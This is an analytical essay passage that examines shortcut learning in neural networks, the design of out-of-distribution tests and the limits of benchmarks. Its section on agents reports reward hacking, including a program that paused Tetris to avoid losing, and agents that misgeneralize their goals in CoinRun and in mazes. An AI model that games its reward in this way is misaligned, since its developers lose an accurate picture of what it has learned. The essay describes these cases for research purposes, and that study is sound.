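The evidence behind the story comes from Scouller (1998), *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*. She asked 206 second-year education students how they had prepared for two assessments of the same course, a multiple-choice exam and a coursework essay. They were more likely to report surface approaches for the exam and deep approaches for the essay. Students who used deep strategies for the exam tended to do worse on it, as did students who used surface strategies for the essay.

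That pattern fits Alice and Bob. But the students reported their own methods, and a correlation cannot show that memorising raised anyone's mark. Geirhos and colleagues claim more than the correlation shows when they write that surface learning "helps rather than hurts" on typical multiple-choice exams.

Geirhos et al. also suggest that essay questions discourage surface learning, much as out-of-distribution tests expose shortcuts. But *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning* (Scouller, 2000) drew on three studies that compared a coursework essay with a multiple-choice exam, a short-answer exam and an essay exam, and students leaned towards surface approaches for every kind of exam. One student complained that writing two essays in about an hour tested memory and speed. Changing the type of question may therefore do little if students still have to answer from memory and under time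 pressure.

Geirhos and colleagues' evidence from outside machine learning is too weak to support their conclusion that shortcut learning "appears to be a ubiquitous characteristic of learning systems". The rats are an anecdote, Scouller's study is a survey, and blocking happens only sometimes. They also mention a principle of least effort from linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane", but listeners still understand the short form, so nothing fails. Showing that shortcut learning is ubiquitous would require measuring how often learners settle for an unintended rule when they could have learned the intended one. Well-known failures cannot establish how often this happens, because people remember them for being failures. The examples do support a more modest claim, that animals and people can also earn a good score in a way the tester never thought of.

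### Morgan's canon for machine learning

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals and that others later named Morgan's canon. Under this rule, a researcher should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one can fairly explain it. In the version for machine learning, people should "never attribute to high-level abilities" what shortcut learning can adequately explain. For example, they should not credit a model with understanding a scene if picking up on a simple correlation would adequately explain its success.

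Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Different processes can produce the same performance.
2. People tend to assume that a machine that succeeds where humans do is using a human strategy.
3. If a simpler process adequately explains a performance, it is the explanation to prefer.
4. So a high score is not enough to credit a model with an ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the score.

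The rats, Hans and the pneumonia classifier all support the first step. The second is a claim about people, and the paper illustrates it with names. Researchers built ImageNet to measure "object recognition" and other datasets to measure "natural language inference", and a model that scores well on one of them seems to have the ability in the name. Yet some language models did well on the inference data by detecting key words. (The paper's parallel claim about ImageNet, that networks mostly count patches of texture, has not held up so well.)

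Showing that a shortcut "adequately" explains a score is hard, because it requires evidence that the shortcut could produce a score that high, and imagining a possible shortcut is much easier. To help check this, Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing a deliberately limited baseline, a model that cannot use the intended features. For a test of questions about a film, the baseline is a model that never receives the film. Other examples are a network that recognises objects from small patches alone and a program that picks the right argument from single cue words.

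Suppose each question about the film has five possible answers, so guessing scores 20 per cent. In this invented example, a model without the film scores 45 per cent and a model with it scores 60. The model without the film gains more than half of the other model's advantage over guessing, so quoting the 60 as a measure of understanding films overstates that understanding. Zech and colleagues had a similar baseline, a rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital, which could account for much of their network's score but not all of it.

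A high baseline score shows that the test has a weakness, but it does not prove that the full model used the same shortcut. A model that has the film might answer the same questions correctly by following the plot. A low baseline score rules out only the shortcuts that this baseline could have used.

### When failure misleads

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object that researchers almost always apply this kind of caution to language models' successes and not to their failures. They separate performance, how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without the competence by cheating, or have the competence but panic and perform badly. When psychologists study people, they allow for both cases.

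One of their cases closely resembles an o.o.d. test. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match people at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models failed at counting, and the test did not isolate reasoning by analogy.

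Unequal test conditions can also make scores a misleading measure of ability. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback and the models had not. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

In a third kind of failure, a network has the ability being tested, but something else it has learned interferes. A network learning to add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can form a general method and still give wrong answers for a while because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

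These cases further support the stricter criterion of Gerigk and colleagues, who count something as a shortcut only when the error matches the unintended feature.

Millière and Rathkopf, whose paper appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, also criticise the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be general. A model that looks up memorised sums is not competent at addition, since it will fail on new ones, but a model that has learned a general method is competent even if no person adds that way. Geirhos and colleagues can accept this, since their definition depends on whether a rule works in new conditions, not on whether people use it.

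Researchers can also misjudge the human side of a comparison. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated idea of human ability. He argues that Morgan's canon does not protect against it. In a draft on deep networks, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he describes experiments that tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas.

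Buckner finds a similar mismatch in the research on images that fool networks. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a pattern of brown curves that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, though people see only a pattern. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list too, they could predict the networks' labels with high accuracy. Buckner says a network may correctly label what the picture looks like but have no way to indicate separately what it is.

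Buckner quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", as do Millière and Rathkopf. The idea is to design an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is true, and to favour neither explanation beforehand. Pfungst did this by accepting in advance that if Hans could answer questions to which nobody present knew the answer, the horse could think. He also took care that Hans did not fail for an irrelevant reason. He alternated the two kinds of test so that unfamiliar conditions would not confuse the horse. Discomfort from the blinders could not explain the errors, because Hans was nearly always right when he wore them but could still see the questioner.

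How much of this counts against Geirhos and colleagues depends on how strictly they mean their canon. Buckner notes that many psychologists take Morgan to mean that researchers should assume the lower process until evidence rules it out. His own reading is weaker: researchers should stay agnostic while both explanations fit the evidence. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, similarly complains that people have often misread the canon as a blanket condemnation of mentalistic explanations. The preprint by Geirhos and colleagues suggests the weaker reading, because they write there that their advice about deep neural networks (DNNs) is "not meant to imply that DNNs cannot acquire high-level abilities". The main text of the published version lacks this sentence and seems harsher without it.

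Morgan's canon covers only how to interpret success. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier, because patients don't benefit from an ability that never shows in the results. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned also has to interpret its failures, and to check whether the test itself caused them, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on the horse.

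### Whether to solve the task at all

The fifth recommendation in the published paper concerns a different mistake, treating a high score as a reason to do the task. Geirhos and colleagues warn that networks will often find some solution whatever the task, so shortcuts can make a questionable or harmful task look perfectly solvable. Their example is a network that assesses credit scores from sensitive demographic information. They write that people should ask whether a task should be solved, and if so whether AI should solve it, before asking whether it is solvable.

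Part of this follows from the canon. If a model predicts who will repay a loan from the group an applicant belongs to, its accuracy is not evidence that it can judge how a particular person handles money. The rest is a moral claim, which better testing will not settle. If the correlation between group and repayment held in every new city and in all later years, the model's rule would pass its out-of-distribution tests and would not be a shortcut by the paper's definition, but the lender would still be turning people down because of their group.

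## Testing on data unlike the training data

A network that relies on a shortcut still generalises, but its rule carries over to new data wherever the features it uses are present, whether or not the object is. Geirhos and colleagues call this a failure to generalise "in the intended direction". They give the example of a pattern of brown curves that standard networks label "guitar" with high confidence. The networks have learned some feature of guitars, perhaps the curve of the body or the strings, and the pattern contains it despite being unlike any picture they have seen. Many other images get the same label, including some that look to people like noise, aeroplanes, cats or food. Rotating an object or adding a little noise, on the other hand, can change a network's answer when it would not change a person's.

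The pattern is an awkward example of a shortcut because none of the network's possible labels is correct for it. Programs that take actions provide clearer examples.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the reward, as shortcut learning. But the trick can keep working in new conditions, as with the program that paused Tetris, and the remedy is a better reward. They also mention robots that adapt to the details of a simulator and then fail in the real world. These robots fit the definition of a shortcut much better.

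In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Unlike a reward hacker, which scores well on the reward it was trained on, these agents score badly on that reward once conditions change.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not just memorise a route. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

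This closely matches the definition of a shortcut. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level and on every new level of the same kind. Their rewards differ only when the coin is moved. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, had learned something different. It gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to them.

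Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent they trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. Another agent, trained with the coin in a fixed place, earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident.

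How much variety is enough depends on the game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied α, the share of training levels on which the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and 1 per cent in the third. They also proved why a small α is dangerous. Suppose that the total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1. An agent with the wrong goal can lose nothing on the levels where the goals agree and at most 1 on the others, so

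average shortfall ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If training accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass. The proof shows only that this can happen. Its likelihood depends on inductive bias, which the proof does not consider.

One proposed remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that selects levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. In one game, this worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the shortcut. It worked less well when such levels were rarer or when the adversary estimated the best achievable reward inaccurately.

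Geirhos and colleagues speak of decision rules and not of goals, and their framework loses a distinction as a result. An agent that gets stuck behind the first crate and one that runs expertly past the coin both fail the o.o.d. test, and the definition classes them together. Langosco and colleagues separate them by asking whether an agent's path τ looks more like the work of a goal-seeker or of a mechanical policy that only reacts to its surroundings:

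p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

If this holds on average and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeker. The probability was 0.07 for the paths of a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

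The distinction matters because competence can make a failure worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck when the experimenters turned its view upside down, but when they paired it with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following and incurred repeated penalties, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random.

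Langosco and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the idea that agents learn goals based on features their inductive bias favours. Shah and colleagues don't cite it, but they reinterpret several image classifiers, including the pneumonia network, as having misgeneralized goals such as "detect hospital". For a classifier, this adds little to saying that its rule uses the hospital. Abdel Sadek and colleagues more usefully compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, but with a shortcut reward function in place of a shortcut policy.

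Describing agents as having goals is useful only if it predicts their behaviour, and in toy mazes it does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour. Most agents were trained on two different objects in turn. Brown and Young then made each agent choose between objects in 276 new pairings. Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

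An agent can also follow a shortcut without failing at its task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run code on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one training run, they put a tag resembling a web-index label before every factual question. When they later put the tag before school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without the tag. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0 against 84.4 per cent), so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut. The effect appeared for web search, which the model had learned to use well, but not for code, where the model's maths had barely improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that competence may make a model more prone to such shortcuts, although they tested only a handful of tags.

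### What makes a good test

Because of failures like these, Geirhos and colleagues want o.o.d. tests to become standard practice. Most benchmarks still rely on i.i.d. tests. A high score on one can give "a false sense of security", and developers who are rewarded for that score have little reason to test further. Geirhos and colleagues hope researchers will find a test simple and effective enough to replace i.i.d. testing altogether.

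Geirhos et al. set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test. First, it needs a clear distribution shift, whether or not people can see it. One way to check for a shift is to train a classifier to tell the training data from the test data. Second, the test needs a well-defined intended solution, which rules out white noise. Third, most current models should struggle with it, because there are countless possible tests and researchers have limited time.

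Requiring a well-defined solution sounds circular, because the test is meant to show whether a model has learned that solution. This isn't a problem for a cow on a beach, since everyone agrees on the answer. It is a problem when the correct behaviour in the new case can't be determined from the training task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines", which the tester has to decide because the training leaves it open.

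Choosing tests because models fail them can make failure look more common than it is. Suppose a network copes with 95 out of 100 realistic changes of conditions, and researchers build a benchmark from the other five. It fails the whole benchmark, and readers may conclude that it fails everywhere. One of the tests Geirhos and colleagues recommend, ImageNet-A, consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. Such collections are useful for finding faults and comparing models, but their failure rates cannot show how common shortcuts are. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own examples, many of which they designed to produce failures.

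Even a high failure rate on a fair test may have little to do with shortcuts. In the robot experiment, Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera viewpoints of two tasks. A model called π0 succeeded in 70 per cent of familiar episodes but none of the swapped ones, and in 99 per cent of the swapped episodes it attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same data, succeeded in only 10 per cent of swapped episodes but never attempted the task that matched the viewpoint. The two models had similar success rates on swapped episodes, although only π0 used the shortcut.

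The argument-comprehension test is a well-known example of a repaired benchmark. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, statements that would link the reason to the claim or to its opposite. The model must pick the warrant that supports the claim. Niven and Kao (2019) found in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT's best score was 77 per cent, three points below that of untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct warrants. To remove this cue, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. A model that uses only the warrants now gets exactly one item in each pair right, whatever cue it relies on. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

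This is strong evidence that the 77 per cent did not measure comprehension of arguments. However, the 53 per cent is not an o.o.d. score, because Niven and Kao both retrained and tested BERT on balanced items. It shows that BERT could not learn the task from this data once the cues were gone, but the original dataset has fewer than 2,000 arguments, so BERT might still learn it from more data.

Some datasets are harder to repair. Verma (2026, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*) audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real ones came from a single news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject category separated the two perfectly. Verma then removed the category, the agency's name and duplicate articles. A simple word-counting model's score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981,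 where 1 is perfect, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words. The remaining clue was the publisher's style, which is present throughout the text, so nobody can balance it the way Niven and Kao balanced "not".

Models trained on this collection did little better than chance at ranking claims in LIAR, a separate set of short political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. The high scores therefore do not carry over, but the drop alone does not establish the cause, because LIAR's statements differ from news articles in length and genre as well as in source. Verma calls this test decisive, but the audit of the categories and the writing style is better evidence of a shortcut.

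### How the tests aged

Geirhos and colleagues expected that benchmarks would have to change as models improved. They cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers re-examined it and found that it, too, contained shortcut opportunities. Geirhos and colleagues also recommended ImageNet-C, which has become dated for a different reason. It adds 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to ordinary photographs. In 2020, the damaged images differed substantially from the clean ImageNet pictures used to train networks. Developers have since trained vision models on huge collections of web images, where blurred and noisy pictures are common.

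Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) for models trained on large web collections. Geirhos and Wieland Brendel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, are also co-authors of this one. The team easily found images with similar corruptions in LAION, a large web collection. They also compared image features using a standard distance measure, which put ImageNet-C about 40 from LAION and their replacement test about 70. Their third argument, that models find the replacement harder, is weaker because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

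The replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions too artificial to be common online. They rebuild the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, cut it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard. There are 273 source pictures in each of 16 broad categories, and each picture appears with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of more than 130,000 test images. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a darkened laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category.

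The best models matched or beat the best human observers. People did better in earlier comparisons, and the 2020 paper relied on that gap when it contrasted networks with human vision. The new result does not mean that these models see as people do, since two observers can score equally well while making different mistakes. The size of any gap also depends partly on the test's designers, who included distortions that are hard for people and set the maximum strength so that either people or one standard model would do no better than chance. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a network will fail on an unfamiliar distortion that a person can handle.

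LAION-C will probably stop being out-of-distribution too, once its distortions or similar ones enter models' training data. Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on what a particular model was trained on, and outsiders cannot check that when a developer keeps the training data secret.

### When familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

Separate o.o.d. tests would be much less necessary if i.i.d. scores predicted o.o.d. scores, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that they often do. The study compared many models on pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, including variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. When each model's scores on a pair were plotted against each other on a suitably adjusted scale, the points fell close to a straight line, so models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. Exceptions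 included some artificial distortions and tissue slides from new hospitals.

Such a line predicts which model will do better, but does not mean the models do well. They can all lose 20 points under a shift and keep the same ranking. A developer could then use the i.i.d. score to choose between two models, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether either is good enough.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the benchmarks can detect shortcuts. A test can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation only if that correlation changes enough to hurt the models that use it. The paper derives conditions under which a shift does this, and shows that under them there should be no strong positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks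 show such a relationship. On this view, the relationship is evidence that shortcuts still work on the shifted data, rather than that the models avoided them.

Cases where the shortcut does fail support this reply. In Verma's audit, DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 0.9995 on familiar topics, compared with 0.9905 for the word-counting model. On new topics, after a correction for the different share of fake articles, DistilBERT scored only 0.689, while the word-counting model scored 0.943. DistilBERT had used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more fully. The ranking of the generative and standard classifiers for toxic comments also reversed between familiar and shifted data.

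But if researchers keep only the benchmarks where the linear relation between i.i.d. and out-of-distribution accuracy fails, they are again selecting for failure, and their results will exaggerate how often shortcuts matter in practice. The satellite and wildlife images that Miller and colleagues used reflect changes that really occur, and a correlation that holds despite them may be safe to use in those settings. A developer who wants to rely on an i.i.d. score needs some reason to think the correlations in the training data will hold where the model will be used. For the pneumonia classifier, checking how common the disease was at each hospital would have been enough to cast doubt on that.
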